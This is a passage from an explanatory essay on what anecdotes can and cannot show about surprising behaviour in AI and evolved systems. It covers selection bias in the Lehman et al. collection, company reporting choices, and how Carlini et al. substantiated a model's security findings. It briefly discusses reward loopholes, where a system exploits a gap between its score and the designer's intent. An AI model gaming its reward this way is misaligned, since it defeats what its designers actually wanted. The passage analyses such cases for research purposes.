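One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. Anecdotes can also be good evidence about causes, because researchers often found the source of the trouble and removed it. Randomising the order of food and poison, for example, was in effect a test of whether the networks relied on that order as a shortcut. A story about a small evolving network may therefore be better evidence about causes than a launch announcement for a much larger model.

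Collections of anecdotes can't be used to estimate how often surprises occur. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 and picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They had no count of the experiments that went as planned.

Selection also affects which kinds of surprise people report. A reward loophole is easy to notice because it produces a suspiciously good score or ruins an experiment. A by-product doesn't affect anything being measured, so it goes unnoticed until someone tries the right test. Lehman and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between the score and the designer's intention is the most common source of surprise in their field. That may be true of the surprises researchers notice, but by-products could be far more common and still go mostly unreported.

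Memory and hindsight can also distort the accounts. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the explanation, so readers may wonder why Sims didn't expect his creatures to fall over. The experimenters can better say whether they were surprised, but their surprise is evidence only about what they expected.

Companies also choose what to report. They tend to announce impressive or dangerous skills and have little reason to list the hundreds of tasks on which a new model did no better than the last one. Outsiders may also be unable to check the details. When Carlini and colleagues published their findings, over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired, so describing them would have been irresponsible. They instead published digital fingerprints of some of the unreleased reports, so that others can later confirm the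 reports existed at the time. They also had security experts review 198 of the model's reports, and the experts agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. These precautions make the claims about the model's performance more credible, but they don't show what was in the training data.
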